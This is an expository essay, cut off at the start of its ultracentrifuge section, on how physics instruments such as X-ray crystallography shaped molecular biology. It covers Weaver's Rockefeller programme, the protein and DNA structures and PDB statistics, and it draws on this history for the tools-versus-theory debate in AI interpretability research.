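# Physics instruments in the making of molecular biology, and what they suggest for AI interpretability

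## How physics came into biology, and the question of tools or theory

Molecular biology is the study of life through the structure and behaviour of its large molecules, chiefly proteins and nucleic acids. It took shape between the 1930s and the 1970s, and much of its equipment, such as X-ray tubes, very fast centrifuges, isotopes and electron microscopes, came from physics and physical chemistry. Some physicists also moved into biology, a few of them with theories about what sets living matter apart. Biologists used the equipment for a long time, but the theories had a more mixed record, and historians still argue about how much they mattered. In research on the insides of artificial neural networks, people now cite this history as a precedent when they disagree over whether to build better instruments or look for better theory.

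### Proteins, genes and the state of knowledge in 1930

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which living things use about twenty kinds. The chain usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Nearly all enzymes, which speed up the cell's chemical reactions, are proteins, and so are antibodies, the haemoglobin in blood and the keratin in hair. DNA is a nucleic acid made of two long strands wound round each other. Each strand carries a row of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and in a typical gene the order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids in a protein. RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, carries a copy of the base order to the place where the cell builds the protein.

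Almost none of this was known in 1930. Chemists had learned from Emil Fischer that proteins consist of amino acids joined by peptide bonds, but they did not know the order of the amino acids in any protein, or even whether a protein was a molecule in the way sugar is. A common view was that proteins were colloids, fine particles dispersed in a liquid, too large to dissolve as sugar does and too small to settle out. Each particle was thought to be a loose aggregate of small molecules, with no fixed size. In *Colloids and Epigenetic Marks*, the historian Deichmann (2015) treats the colloid school as a scientific fashion that displaced the nineteenth-century idea of giant molecules. The disagreement mattered because if a protein had no definite structure, there was little sense in weighing it or trying to locate its atoms.

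Two results from 1926 were evidence against the colloid view, and *Happy 100th, structural biology* (Phillips and Lattman, 2025) dates the birth of the field to them in hindsight. James Sumner crystallised urease, an enzyme from the jack bean. Crystals need identical units, and Sumner's crystals showed very high enzyme activity when dissolved, so the enzyme and the protein had to be the same. In Sweden, Theodor Svedberg spun haemoglobin in his new ultracentrifuge and found that its particles weighed about 66,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom, with strong signs that they were all alike. Only Svedberg's result needed a new physical instrument. Neither result settled the argument at once. The eminent chemist Richard Willstätter had maintained that enzymes could not be proteins, and according to Phillips and Lattman, it took a decade, ten more papers from Sumner and much work by other groups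 before the view that they are proteins was accepted.

Biologists knew even less about genes. Geneticists could place them on chromosomes but could only guess what they were made of, and they usually guessed protein. Nucleic acid seemed too monotonous to be the genetic material. According to the tetranucleotide hypothesis, as the historian Olby (1990) explains in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, every nucleic acid contained its four bases in equal amounts and in a repeating order, which left very little room for variety. If genes and their products were both proteins, nothing needed translating from one kind of molecule into another, so nobody asked the questions about a genetic code that later occupied the field. The assumption that genes were protein began to give way in 1944, when Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA could transfer a heritable trait from dead bacteria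 to live ones. Five years later Erwin Chargaff used chromatography, a method of separating mixtures that a botanist had invented, to measure the bases in the DNA of four very different organisms. He found proportions that were incompatible with the tetranucleotide hypothesis.

### Weaver's programme

A large part of the money for bringing physical instruments into biology came from the Rockefeller Foundation, which followed the ideas of one administrator, Warren Weaver. Weaver was a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin who had written a textbook on electromagnetic theory with the physicist Max Mason. Mason became president of the foundation in 1930 and asked Weaver to New York the next year. According to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987), Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and that they should pay for applying the methods and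 machines of the physical sciences to it. He also said he was the wrong man to run such a programme because he had no training in biology. The trustees appointed him anyway in January 1932 and adopted the programme in 1933.

This was a sharp change from the years before 1932, when the various Rockefeller boards gave nearly $44 million to the natural sciences and, where they named a field, gave almost four times as much to the physical sciences as to the biological ones. Weaver's division had roughly $2 million a year, which by Rees's account was a large part of all the research money then available in the United States.

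Weaver explained his reasons in a history of the programme that fills much of the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958). Before 1900, he wrote, physicists had become good at solving problems with two variables, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. They later learned to handle billions of variables at once, provided the variables were disorderly enough for averages to hold. Nobody can in practice calculate the paths of fifteen balls on a billiard table, but with millions of balls on a very large table, physicists can use statistical mechanics to calculate how many strike a length of rail each second. Living things fit neither case because their many parts all depend on one another, a condition Weaver called "organized complexity". A biologist therefore cannot take a heart out of an animal and study it as one would a spring from a watch.

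Weaver thought the tools of the simpler sciences could help with a problem of this kind partly because a complex problem contains many simpler ones that can be taken separately. He also thought that explanations become more general as one goes down in scale, from the organism to the cell and then to molecules and atoms, and biologists could not get down that far with a scalpel and a light microscope. Weaver first published this scheme in 1947, so it is better treated as a considered defence than as a record of what the trustees had in mind. The memorandum they read in 1933 made a plainer point, that understanding of inanimate forces had moved ahead of understanding of living ones.

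The name "molecular biology" came five years into the programme. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938) has a section headed "Molecular Biology", which describes a new biology that had begun as "a small but significant salient" in biological research. The section lists the ultracentrifuge, the spectroscope, X-rays, the electron microscope, "tagged atoms" and electrophoresis (separation by electric charge). That year's grants included $51,000 over five years to the University of Leeds for William Astbury's X-ray studies of the proteins in wool, muscle and nerve, and $71,500 to Columbia University for tracing food through the body with heavy isotopes. The University of California received $30,000 towards a new cyclotron, a machine designed by Ernest Lawrence that accelerates charged particles and can make ordinary elements radioactive. The physicists at the University of Rochester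 already had a cyclotron, and a grant of $35,000 paid for running it at night to supply seven other departments.

One of the Rochester customers, the geneticist Curt Stern, raised fruit flies on radioactive phosphorus to see whether it caused mutations. The experiment was reasonable, since chromosomes contain nucleic acid and nucleic acid contains phosphorus. But in its 1938 report, the Rockefeller Foundation still described the relation of nucleic acid to the genes as "not clearly understood". Biologists were using the tools well before anyone knew which molecule was most important to study with them.

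The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that Weaver is widely credited with coining the term "molecular biology", but in a letter to Francis Crick, Weaver (1965) wrote that he did not know when the phrase was first used. He defined it as the application of the techniques of the physical sciences, at the molecular level or below, to basic biological problems. Under that definition, it is true by definition that tools made the field. Crick's generation mostly used the term more narrowly, for the study of how nucleic acids specify proteins. Defining the field by its subject, the large molecules of life, leaves open whether tools or theory made it.

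The programme was at least as much chemical as physical. Between 1932 and 1959 it spent $88.3 million, of which nearly a third went to agriculture and $48.9 million to experimental biology proper. Only 6.7 per cent of the money for experimental biology, or about $3.3 million, came under the heading "biology and physics", which covered radiation biology, structure studies and instrumentation. The borderland of biology and chemistry received about three times as much. These figures probably understate spending on instruments, because a grant for physical chemistry could easily include a centrifuge, and Weaver admitted that someone else would have sorted many of the grants differently.

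It is also hard to say what the money achieved, because each grant was, as Weaver put it, an experiment without a control. The geneticist George Beadle later counted eighteen Nobel laureates between 1954 and 1965 whose work touched molecular biology. Rees reports that fifteen of them had received Rockefeller support, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. So the Foundation was not just funding scientists who were already famous. But the count does not show that the fifteen would have failed without the grants, and it leaves out everyone who took the money and made no great discovery.

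### Separating, identifying and seeing

Weaver sorted the new tools by what they did for the biologist. A cell contains thousands of substances mixed together, so the work starts with separating them, which requires some property in which they differ. Filters use size, centrifuges use density among other properties, and electrophoresis uses electric charge. Chromatography, in its original form, lets a mixture seep through a column of powder in which some substances travel faster than others.

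Identification means finding out what the separated substances are, and some of the best tools for this were living organisms. The Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 report describes a strain of bread mould that has lost the ability to make thiamine, a B vitamin. To test a sample for thiamine, researchers add the sample to thiamine-free food and see whether the mould grows. Physics enters this procedure only through the X-rays that can produce such mutants.

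Weaver used "seeing" to mean any procedure that reveals structure well enough for the experimenter to draw a picture at the end. A light microscope cannot resolve details much smaller than half the wavelength of the light, around a ten-thousandth of a centimetre, and most viruses are smaller than that. Electron microscopes had reached a ten-millionth of a centimetre by the time he wrote. X-ray diffraction showed still finer detail, but indirectly. The film records only the pattern in which the rays leave the specimen, and Weaver stressed that nobody could calculate a large structure directly from it. The crystallographer guessed at an arrangement of atoms, calculated the pattern it would produce, compared that with the recorded pattern and tried again, sometimes for years.

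Weaver had a stake in this history, and he said himself that his training had made him too enthusiastic about whatever can be measured exactly. He also conceded that biologists had invented some of the tools and that their demands had led to others, including the newer kinds of microscope. Still, he thought that most of the modern equipment had come from the physical sciences.

### What the claim is

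Other physicists were drawn to biology by questions of theory. Niels Bohr suggested in a 1932 lecture that life might require principles beyond those of ordinary physics and chemistry. Max Delbrück took up biology partly in that hope, and Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944) drew readers to the problem of the gene. Olby finds only two molecular biologists, Delbrück and Gunther Stent, who seem to have been moved by Bohr's hope, and he points out that most of the founders had not trained as physicists. Crick, Delbrück and Maurice Wilkins had, but Max Perutz was a chemist, Salvador Luria a physician, and James Watson, François Jacob and Jacques Monod came from biology. The two routes also overlapped, since Weaver's grants partly supported Delbrück, who later said he could hardly have made his contributions without them.

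The claim at issue is that molecular biology kept the instruments of physics but not its theories. Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Nobel laureate, expressed the underlying attitude when he arrived in the United States in 1947, saying that if he had to do without modern instruments and rely on his imagination, he would rather write poetry. The claim would be wrong if a physicist's general account of the gene predicted facts that nobody had yet observed and biologists kept it, or if the decisive tools turned out to be the work of chemists and biologists.

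The claim that physics gave biology "tools rather than theory" is definite only if we distinguish two kinds of theory. A theory of the subject is a general account of the thing studied, such as the gene, that predicts facts not yet observed. A theory of the instrument explains how the instrument's output arises. Reading a diffraction pattern requires a theory of how X-rays scatter from regularly spaced atoms, and calculating a molecular weight from the movement of a boundary in a spinning tube requires a theory of sedimentation. Rees notes that a paper Weaver wrote with Mason in 1924 turned out to contain the fundamental mathematical theory of the high-speed centrifuge. Molecular biology used theories of the instrument everywhere, and the claim would be plainly false if it denied this, so the dispute is about theories of the subject.

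Some work doesn't fit clearly into either category. Linus Pauling's research on chemical bonds, which the Rockefeller Archive Center lists among the Foundation's major investments, produced a general theory of molecules, not an explanation of an instrument or a theory of life. People building models of proteins used it to judge which arrangements of atoms were likely. A fair test of the claim has to count such cases separately rather than assign them to whichever side they would support.

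The same distinction matters for artificial neural networks. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network does well on many examples. When the trained network processes an input, such as a sentence, it computes further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Researchers can copy out every weight and activation exactly, which no biologist could do with a cell, but they cannot see from the numbers alone why the network gave one answer and not another. They cite molecular biology because it too began with a complicated system whose working parts nobody could name, and because it advanced quickly once the right instruments were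 available. Some of them conclude that tools should come first. Whether the history supports this depends on what each instrument contributed and how much its users already had to know about the molecules they were studying.

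## X-ray crystallography and the structures of DNA and proteins

X-ray crystallographers work out where the atoms in a material are from how it scatters X-rays. Physicists developed the method in 1912 and 1913, and by 1960 it had helped researchers discover the double helix of DNA and the first two protein structures. Both results depended on the theory of how X-rays scatter, but the DNA work relied more on other knowledge. For the proteins, Max Perutz and his Cambridge colleague John Kendrew found a way to measure nearly everything they needed. Nobody managed that for DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick built a model, which turned out to be right, from chemical knowledge and other researchers' measurements.

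### From scattered X-rays to a map of electrons

Bonded atoms lie about 1 to 3 ångströms apart (an ångström, written Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), a distance thousands of times shorter than the wavelength of visible light. X-rays have wavelengths of the right size, but nobody has the materials to build an effective X-ray microscope (Curry, 2015, *Structural Biology*). Crystallographers therefore record the scattered rays directly and calculate the image a lens would have formed.

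In 1912 the German physicist Max von Laue reasoned that a crystal, in which the same group of atoms repeats in three directions, should scatter X-rays as a finely ruled grating scatters light. His colleagues Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping passed X-rays through a crystal and found a regular pattern of spots on their photographic plate. At the end of that year Lawrence Bragg found a simple way to explain the spots, by treating the crystal as a stack of parallel planes of atoms that each reflect a little of the beam.

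A ray that reflects from the second plane travels further than one that reflects from the first. If the planes are a distance d apart and the beam meets them at an angle θ, the extra distance is d sin θ on the way in and the same again on the way out. The two rays reinforce each other only if this extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ. That condition is Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

X-ray tubes with a copper target emit X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 Å. For layers 3.4 Å apart and n = 1, sin θ is 1.54 / 6.8, or 0.226, so θ is about 13 degrees. Reflection deflects the beam by twice that angle, and on a flat film 10 centimetres behind the specimen it makes a mark about 4.9 centimetres from the centre. For a repeat of 34 Å, θ is only 1.3 degrees and the mark falls less than half a centimetre from the centre. Large spacings therefore appear near the middle of the film and fine detail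 near the edge. When crystallographers give a structure "at 2 Å resolution", they mean they used the spots out to a spacing of 2 Å.

The positions of the spots give the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, or unit cell. The arrangement of atoms inside the cell affects only how bright each spot is. Bragg relied on this distinction to work out his first structures, in a paper that *Golden oldies* (Massera and Helliwell, 2023) includes among ten that crystallographers ought to read. Potassium and chlorine scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern from potassium chloride looks like that of a simple cubic array of identical atoms. Sodium and chlorine scatter differently, and common salt gives a more complicated pattern with a repeat twice as long. Bragg compared the two patterns and assigned both salts the same alternating arrangement. He later described the evidence as "indirect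 and slender", but the structure was correct.

To handle anything larger, crystallographers need the mathematics of waves. Three whole numbers h, k and l label each spot. A wave that scatters from an atom at position x, y, z in the cell arrives with a phase, meaning a point in its cycle from crest to trough and back, of 2π(hx + ky + lz). Adding the waves from all the atoms, each with a strength f that depends on its number of electrons, gives a total that crystallographers call the structure factor:

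F(hkl) = Σ f · exp[2πi(hx + ky + lz)]

This total has an amplitude |F| and a phase α. The brightness of the spot is proportional to the square of the amplitude. The calculation also runs backwards. The density of electrons at any point in the cell is a Fourier sum, a sum of ripples, with one term for every spot:

ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F(hkl)| · cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − α(hkl)]

Here V is the volume of the cell. The amplitude determines how strong each ripple is, and the phase determines where its crests fall. Peaks in the finished map mark atoms, or clumps of atoms if the resolution is poor.

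Film records only brightness, which gives every amplitude but no phases. Perutz (1962) wrote in *X-ray analysis of haemoglobin* that half the information needed for the image is therefore missing. A hypothetical repeating strip shows how much the phases matter. It has two ripples of equal strength, one that fits once into the repeat and one that fits twice. If both have a crest at the left-hand edge, they add up to one tall peak there, as if the strip held a single atom. If the shorter ripple is shifted by half its own wavelength, two equal peaks replace the tall one, one on either side of the edge, but the film would look the same.

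Early crystallographers got round the phase problem by the trial and error that Weaver described. They guessed the arrangement of the atoms, calculated the phases from that guess, and combined them with the measured amplitudes in a Fourier sum. If the guess was roughly correct, the sum showed the atoms more accurately. Bragg used such sums in 1929 to locate the oxygen atoms in the mineral diopside, which had been hard to place. But the method required the crystallographer to know most of the answer in advance, because there were too many combinations of phases to try. Even in the easiest case, where symmetry allows each phase only two values, a hundred spots permit about 10³⁰ combinations, and a protein crystal gives tens of thousands of spots.

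### Pepsin crystals in their own liquid

With proteins, an earlier obstacle was that their crystals gave no spots. In 1934 J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer at Cambridge, received crystals of the digestive enzyme pepsin from Theodor Svedberg's laboratory in Uppsala. Strandberg, Dickerson and Rossmann, who had all worked with Perutz or Kendrew, report in *50 Years of Protein Structure Analysis* (2009) that the crystals had grown in a tube that a visiting scientist left standing after purifying the protein. Some were two millimetres long. When Bernal put one in the X-ray beam, he got a vague blur, as others had with other proteins.

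He then looked at the crystals under a microscope and saw that they turned white and lost their optical properties soon after leaving the liquid they had grown in. So he sealed a wet crystal in a thin glass capillary, and the film came out covered with spots. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) published the result in *Nature* that May. They had used the same X-ray apparatus and changed only how they prepared the specimen, after examining the crystals with an ordinary microscope.

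The photograph also counted against the colloid theory of proteins, since loose aggregates of varying size could not give sharp spots at wide angles. Curry calls it as much a conceptual advance as a technological one, because it meant there was a definite structure to look for. This seems right. X-ray crystallography settled a question about proteins before it could locate a single atom in one.

### How Perutz recovered the phases

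Perutz, a chemist from Vienna, joined Bernal's group in 1936 and soon obtained good crystals of haemoglobin. Bragg, who became head of the Cavendish Laboratory shortly afterwards, got him a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Perutz said in his Nobel lecture that without it the work would probably not have got beyond its initial stages. For fifteen years Perutz had excellent X-ray photographs that he could not interpret. He proposed a model in which rod-like chains ran parallel through the molecule, but it was entirely wrong.

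Crystallographers recovered the missing phases by isomorphous replacement, a method J. M. Robertson had used on small organic molecules in Glasgow. When a heavy atom is attached to every molecule in a crystal without disturbing anything else, the spots in the diffraction pattern stay in place, but some grow brighter and others fainter. These changes carry information about the phases. Few people thought the method would work on a protein, because a mercury atom has only 80 electrons and haemoglobin has thousands of other atoms.

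Perutz measured how strongly haemoglobin crystals scatter X-rays compared with the incoming beam, and found the scattering surprisingly weak. The waves from the many light atoms mostly cancel, which makes an added heavy atom easier to detect. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 5,000 light atoms with seven electrons each. If they all scattered in step, the total would be 35,000 units, and the 80 units from a mercury atom would barely change it. With random phases, the typical total is only 7 times the square root of 5,000, or about 500. Adding 80 to that changes the amplitude by up to 16 per cent and the brightness by up to a third.

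A biochemist at Harvard, who was comparing normal and sickle-cell haemoglobin, had found that mercury would bind to the protein's sulphur-containing groups without affecting its uptake of oxygen, a good sign that the protein's shape had not changed. In 1953 Vernon Ingram made a suitable mercury compound for Perutz, who could see the differences on the X-ray film while it was still wet and fetched Bragg to the darkroom to see them. The speaker who introduced the two prizewinners in 1962 recalled that Bragg had compared the heavy atom to a gold star painted on the forehead of a maharaja's elephant (speech reprinted on the blog Sandwalk, 2007).

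The phase follows from a triangle. The wave from the crystal with mercury is the sum of the wave from the protein (P) and the wave from the mercury (H), so the amplitudes obey the cosine rule:

|F(PH)|² = |F(P)|² + |F(H)|² + 2 |F(P)| |F(H)| cos(α(P) − α(H))

Suppose a spot has an amplitude of 500 without mercury and 540 with it, and that mercury alone would give 80. The cosine of the angle between the protein's phase and the mercury's is then 0.44, so the two phases differ by 64 degrees. The equation doesn't show in which direction, which leaves two candidates for the protein's phase. A second compound with a heavy atom at a different place gives another pair of candidates, and in principle only one value belongs to both pairs. Measurement errors make the match inexact, which is why Perutz used six compounds for horse haemoglobin.

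The method also requires the positions of the heavy atoms. Crystallographers found these with a function that Arthur Patterson devised in 1934. It uses only amplitudes, and its peaks show the distances and directions between pairs of atoms. The peaks for a whole protein overlap too much to interpret, but those for a few heavy atoms are readable. Michael Rossmann later worked out how to relate the heavy atoms in one compound to those in another.

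All of this theory is about how the instrument works and assumes nothing about what a protein looks like, so a crystallographer with no idea of the structure, or a wrong one, could in principle get the right map.

### Myoglobin at 6 Å and at 2 Å

Kendrew applied the method to myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle and is about a quarter the size of haemoglobin. In his Nobel lecture, *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins* (1962), he admitted that he had taken up crystallography with almost no idea how far it fell short of the task. He chose myoglobin because it was small and easy to crystallise, and because no competitors were studying it. His group searched the animal kingdom for a source and settled on the sperm whale, using material from Peru and the Antarctic.

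Myoglobin lacks the sulphur groups to which Perutz had attached mercury, so Kendrew's chemists crystallised the protein with one metal compound after another and looked for changes in the diffraction pattern. They tried several hundred before they found a few that worked, and Kendrew said they had no sound theory to guide them.

He planned the analysis in stages because the work grows quickly with resolution. The useful spots lie inside a sphere in a three-dimensional space with coordinates h, k and l. Halving the finest spacing doubles the sphere's radius, so it contains eight times as many spots. Going from 6 Å to 2 Å multiplies the number by about 27.

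| Stage | Resolution | Spots in the final sum | What the map could separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6 Å | 400 | protein chains |
| 1959 | 2 Å | nearly 10,000 | groups of atoms |
| in progress in 1962 | 1.4 Å | about 25,000 | most neighbouring atoms, just |

The Fourier sum for the 6 Å map took 70 minutes on EDSAC I, one of the few electronic computers then in operation. Kendrew believed that his group's early sums were the first crystallographic calculations run on an electronic computer. The 2 Å map required far more measurement and computation. His staff measured the darkness of about a quarter of a million spots, on films from several heavy-atom compounds and at several exposures, with an average error of 2 to 4 per cent. The final sum gave the density at about 100,000 points and took twelve hours on EDSAC II, not counting the preparatory calculations. Perutz put the number of additions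 and subtractions at about five billion. He thought the work would have been impossible before high-speed computers, and that computers had always become powerful enough just in time.

The 6 Å map showed dense rods joined by corners, and a flat disc where the iron-containing haem group sits. The chain followed an irregular path through the molecule, which had no symmetry. Nobody had predicted this; Phillips and Lattman observe that people had expected an orderly packing.

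At 2 Å the rods became hollow cylinders, as an earlier prediction had suggested. In 1951 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had proposed that protein chains often coil into a spiral called the α-helix, and the atoms on Kendrew's cylinders fitted their published coordinates within the error of the measurement. The prediction also helped Kendrew's group interpret the rest of the structure, because the helices gave them fixed points from which to follow the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another. They identified about two-thirds of the amino acids this way and compared their list with fragments that Allen Edmundson was analysing chemically in New York. The comparison corrected errors in both sets of results.

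For the last stage Kendrew stopped using heavy atoms and returned to the older approach. He calculated phases from the 825 atoms he could already place, combined them with the measured amplitudes, and looked for faint "ghosts" of missing atoms in the new map. The next round used 925 of the 1,260 non-hydrogen atoms. This method is quick and effective, but the phases come from the assumed structure, so an atom put in the wrong place tends to reappear there in the map. Kendrew could use it safely because his starting model came from experimental phases.

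Haemoglobin took longer, but by 1962 Perutz had reached a resolution of 5.5 Å, enough to follow its four chains and see that each was folded much like myoglobin. To his surprise, the four haem groups, which affect one another's uptake of oxygen, lay far apart. He also compared horse haemoglobin carrying oxygen with human haemoglobin without it, and found that two of the chains had moved apart by more than 7 Å. This suggested how distant haem groups might influence each other, though he noted that he had compared two species and that the point still needed proof.

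### What Astbury and Pauling made of fibres

Many biological molecules do not readily form large crystals. Wool, hair and DNA come as fibres, in which long molecules lie roughly parallel but are rotated at random about their long axes. A fibre's X-ray pattern has a few dozen smeared spots at most, which is too few for the heavy-atom method, so researchers have to propose a structure and check whether it fits the pattern.

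William Astbury, the physicist at Leeds whose wool studies Weaver supported, found in the 1930s that keratin gives one X-ray pattern when relaxed, which he called alpha, and another when stretched, which he called beta. A strong spot in the alpha pattern corresponded to a repeat of 5.1 Å, which he took to be the distance at which some unit of the chain recurred. His observations were good, and he made the important finding that the chain unfolds when stretched, but the flat folded chain he proposed for the alpha form was wrong.

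The 5.1 Å spot then misled other people. *Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination* explains how model-builders could use such a spot to rule out every structure that lacked the repeat. Bragg, Kendrew and Perutz kept to the 5.1 Å repeat when they listed possible helices in 1950, and the correct one was not on their list. Pauling began from chemistry. He and Corey knew the bond lengths and angles in amino acids and small peptides from exact crystal structures, and they knew that the atoms around each peptide bond lie in one plane. A chain that obeys these rules and forms good hydrogen bonds with itself can coil with 3.6 amino acids per turn and a repeat every 5.4 Å. Pauling published this helix even though its repeat did not match the 5.1 Å spot.

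Perutz realised that such a helix, with a rise of 1.5 Å for each amino acid, should produce a spot at that spacing. By Bragg's law, the spot would lie at a θ of about 31 degrees, further out than people usually looked. He tilted a hair to bring the spot into view and found it. The explanation of the 5.1 Å figure came later. In keratin, the helices wind round each other, and the tilt shortens the repeat along the fibre. The 5.1 Å measurement was accurate, but everyone had misinterpreted it.

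This is the best example in the early history of theory mattering more than tools, although the theory was about chemical bonds in general, not life. The theory also rested on X-ray measurements of small crystals, so Pauling's advantage was partly that he trusted the better data.

### DNA as a test of tool against theory

Astbury made similar mistakes with DNA. He and Florence Bell published the first useful photographs in 1939. He correctly measured a spacing of 3.4 Å between the bases, which he pictured as a stack of flat plates. But he wrongly thought that the larger repeat was 27 Å, that the sugars lay parallel to the bases, and that the four bases repeated in a fixed order, as the tetranucleotide hypothesis required.

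Part of the trouble was Astbury's specimen, which was probably a mixture of two forms of DNA. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist at King's College London, and her student Raymond Gosling found that DNA fibres change form with the humidity. The drier A form repeats about every 28 Å and the wetter B form every 34 Å. Franklin and Gosling also had purer DNA, prepared by Rudolf Signer in Switzerland. With controlled humidity and well-aligned fibres, they took a photograph of the B form in 1952 that was far clearer than Bell's.

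The diffraction pattern has dark arcs at the top and bottom and a cross of smaller marks in the middle. The arcs correspond to a spacing of 3.4 Å along the fibre, or θ of 13 degrees in the example above. The marks in the cross lie on evenly spaced horizontal lines, whose spacing corresponds to a repeat of 34 Å. Dividing 34 by 3.4 gives ten units per repeat, or ten per turn if the molecule is a helix.

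Recognising the cross as evidence for a helix requires knowing how helices scatter X-rays, which William Cochran, Crick and Vladimir Vand had worked out in 1952 with proteins in mind. They showed that the amplitude on the nth line from the centre follows a Bessel function, Jₙ(2πrR), where r is the helix's radius and R is the sideways distance from the pattern's vertical axis. Bessel functions are wave-like curves that stay near zero for longer before first rising as n increases. Their first peaks come at 1.84, 3.05 and 4.20 for n = 1, 2 and 3, so the marks step outwards from line to line and form the arms of an X. For a pitch of 34 Å, the angle of the arms fits a radius of about 10 Å. A helix made of separate units rather than a smooth wire also produces a second X. With ten units per turn, this X is centred on the tenth line, which accounts for the dark arcs.

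The same mathematics also provides evidence about the number of strands. Adding a second, identical strand, shifted along the axis by a fraction s of a turn, multiplies the brightness on line n by 4cos²(πns). The fourth line is missing from the DNA pattern. Two strands separated by three-eighths of a turn, with unequal grooves between them, would explain this because the factor is zero when n = 4.

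Franklin and Gosling (1953) cited this theory when they published the photograph in *Molecular Configuration in Sodium Thymonucleate*. The picture revealed little without the theory, as an earlier case at Leeds shows. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* recounts that Elwyn Beighton, working in Astbury's laboratory there, photographed the same cross in 1951, almost a year before Franklin and Gosling, but Astbury did not publish it.

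Watson and Crick took no DNA photographs. Early in 1953 Maurice Wilkins, Franklin's colleague at King's, showed Watson the B photograph without her knowledge. In mid-February Perutz gave Crick a report on the King's unit that contained more of her results. *The DNA Story, Part III* singles out her conclusion that the phosphate groups were on the outside of the molecule and her discovery of the symmetry of the A form. This symmetry meant that the structure looks the same after half a turn about an axis at right angles to the fibre, and Crick realised that this implied two chains running in opposite directions.

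The X-ray work supplied the pitch, the spacing, the approximate radius, the position of the phosphates and the direction of the chains. Even a perfect photograph of this kind would not have shown which bases paired, because film does not record the phases needed to calculate an electron-density map, and the pattern from a fibre is an average over every sequence in the specimen.

The base pairing came from chemistry. Chargaff had found that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine. Watson and Crick built models as Pauling had, with standard bond lengths and angles. At first Watson used textbook formulas that had some hydrogen atoms in the wrong places, but the chemist Jerry Donohue, who shared their office, corrected him. Watson then moved cardboard cut-outs of the bases around until he saw that adenine with thymine, and guanine with cytosine, make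 hydrogen-bonded pairs of the same overall shape. These pairings explain Chargaff's ratios, and because either pair fits between the two chains in either orientation without bending them, the bases along one chain can come in any order.

*A structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* credits an earlier model by the Norwegian crystallographer Sven Furberg with the general arrangement of each chain. Furberg had set the sugar roughly at right angles to the base, which corrected Astbury. Curry describes the double helix as "a highly educated guess" that bypassed the phase problem because the molecule was simple and symmetrical. Kendrew noted that the question of nucleic acid structure was answered before his own, even though it had been posed later.

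The failed attempts to solve DNA's structure are more informative than the success about whether the tool or the theory was responsible. Just before Watson and Crick published, Pauling, the world's leading structural chemist, proposed an incorrect structure with three strands and the phosphates packed in the middle. He had used the method that gave him the α-helix, but relied on old photographs like Astbury's. Watson and Crick had made a similar mistake in 1951, when they had only Watson's faulty memory of a talk by Franklin. Both attempts relied on model-building without good measurements. *The DNA Story, Part III*, however, concludes that although Franklin was in a position to go forward, the structure would have remained out of reach unless somebody built models.

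To work out the structure of DNA, Watson and Crick needed X-ray photographs, a theory of how helices scatter X-rays, and a good deal of chemistry. They did not use a theory of the gene. Schrödinger's suggestion that the gene is an "aperiodic crystal" had helped to interest them in the problem, but it did not determine any distance or angle in the structure. The scattering theory was part of the X-ray method, but the chemistry came from neither that method nor any physicist's account of life. Because chemists supplied the decisive last step, the case supports only a weak form of the claim that biology kept the tools of physics and not its theories.

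The evidence for the model was also incomplete. *Beyond the double helix* points out that fibre data cannot show how the structure varies with the sequence, and that a small minority continued to doubt the pairing. Crystallographers could not see individual base pairs along a full turn of the helix until around 1980, after chemists had learned to make and crystallise short pieces of DNA with a chosen sequence. Richard Dickerson, who had worked on the 2 Å map of myoglobin, led one of the groups that did this work. Most biologists had accepted the double helix long before then, largely because it immediately suggested how a gene might be copied.

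### How many structures, and by which method

Since 1971 crystallographers have placed their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It grew slowly at first. According to *PDB Statistics*, from the archive's American partner, RCSB PDB, the archive released 16 X-ray structures in 1980 and did not pass a thousand in a year until 1994. Since about 2016 it has released around 10,000 a year. RCSB PDB's counts for electron microscopy, which now chiefly means imaging frozen molecules without crystals, follow a different pattern.

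| Year of release | X-ray crystallography | Electron microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,236 | 14 |
| 2010 | 7,156 | 57 |
| 2020 | 11,194 | 2,386 |
| 2024 | 9,196 | 5,791 |

Most researchers ask the archive to hold a new structure until their paper appears, so releases lag behind deposits. In 2025 researchers deposited a record 20,974 structures, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. X-ray crystallography accounted for 53.1 per cent of them, electron microscopy for 45.3 per cent and nuclear magnetic resonance, which works on molecules in solution, for 1.3 per cent. In the first quarter of 2026 electron microscopy overtook X-ray crystallography, accounting for 54.5 per cent of 5,306 new structures, compared with 44.5 per cent for X-rays (RCSB PDB, 2026). The whole archive now holds more than 260,000 structures, according to PDBj, its Japanese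 partner.

In 1962, Kendrew expected that people would one day predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and that crystallographers could then go out of business, "perhaps with a certain sense of relief". AlphaFold, an AI system trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, now makes such predictions for most proteins, but the number of measured structures is still rising.

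## The ultracentrifuge: weighing molecules and separating them by density

An ultracentrifuge spins a liquid so fast that the molecules dissolved in it move outward (sedimentation). The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg built the first one in the 1920s to study colloids. It works on molecules in solution, so biochemists could use it on proteins nobody had managed to crystallise. Long before Kendrew's map of myoglobin, it gave good evidence that all the molecules of a given protein have the same weight. Svedberg also inferred a general law about proteins from his measurements, but it was wrong. In 1958 two researchers in California used a commercial ultracentrifuge to separate molecules by density and found out how bacteria copy their DNA.

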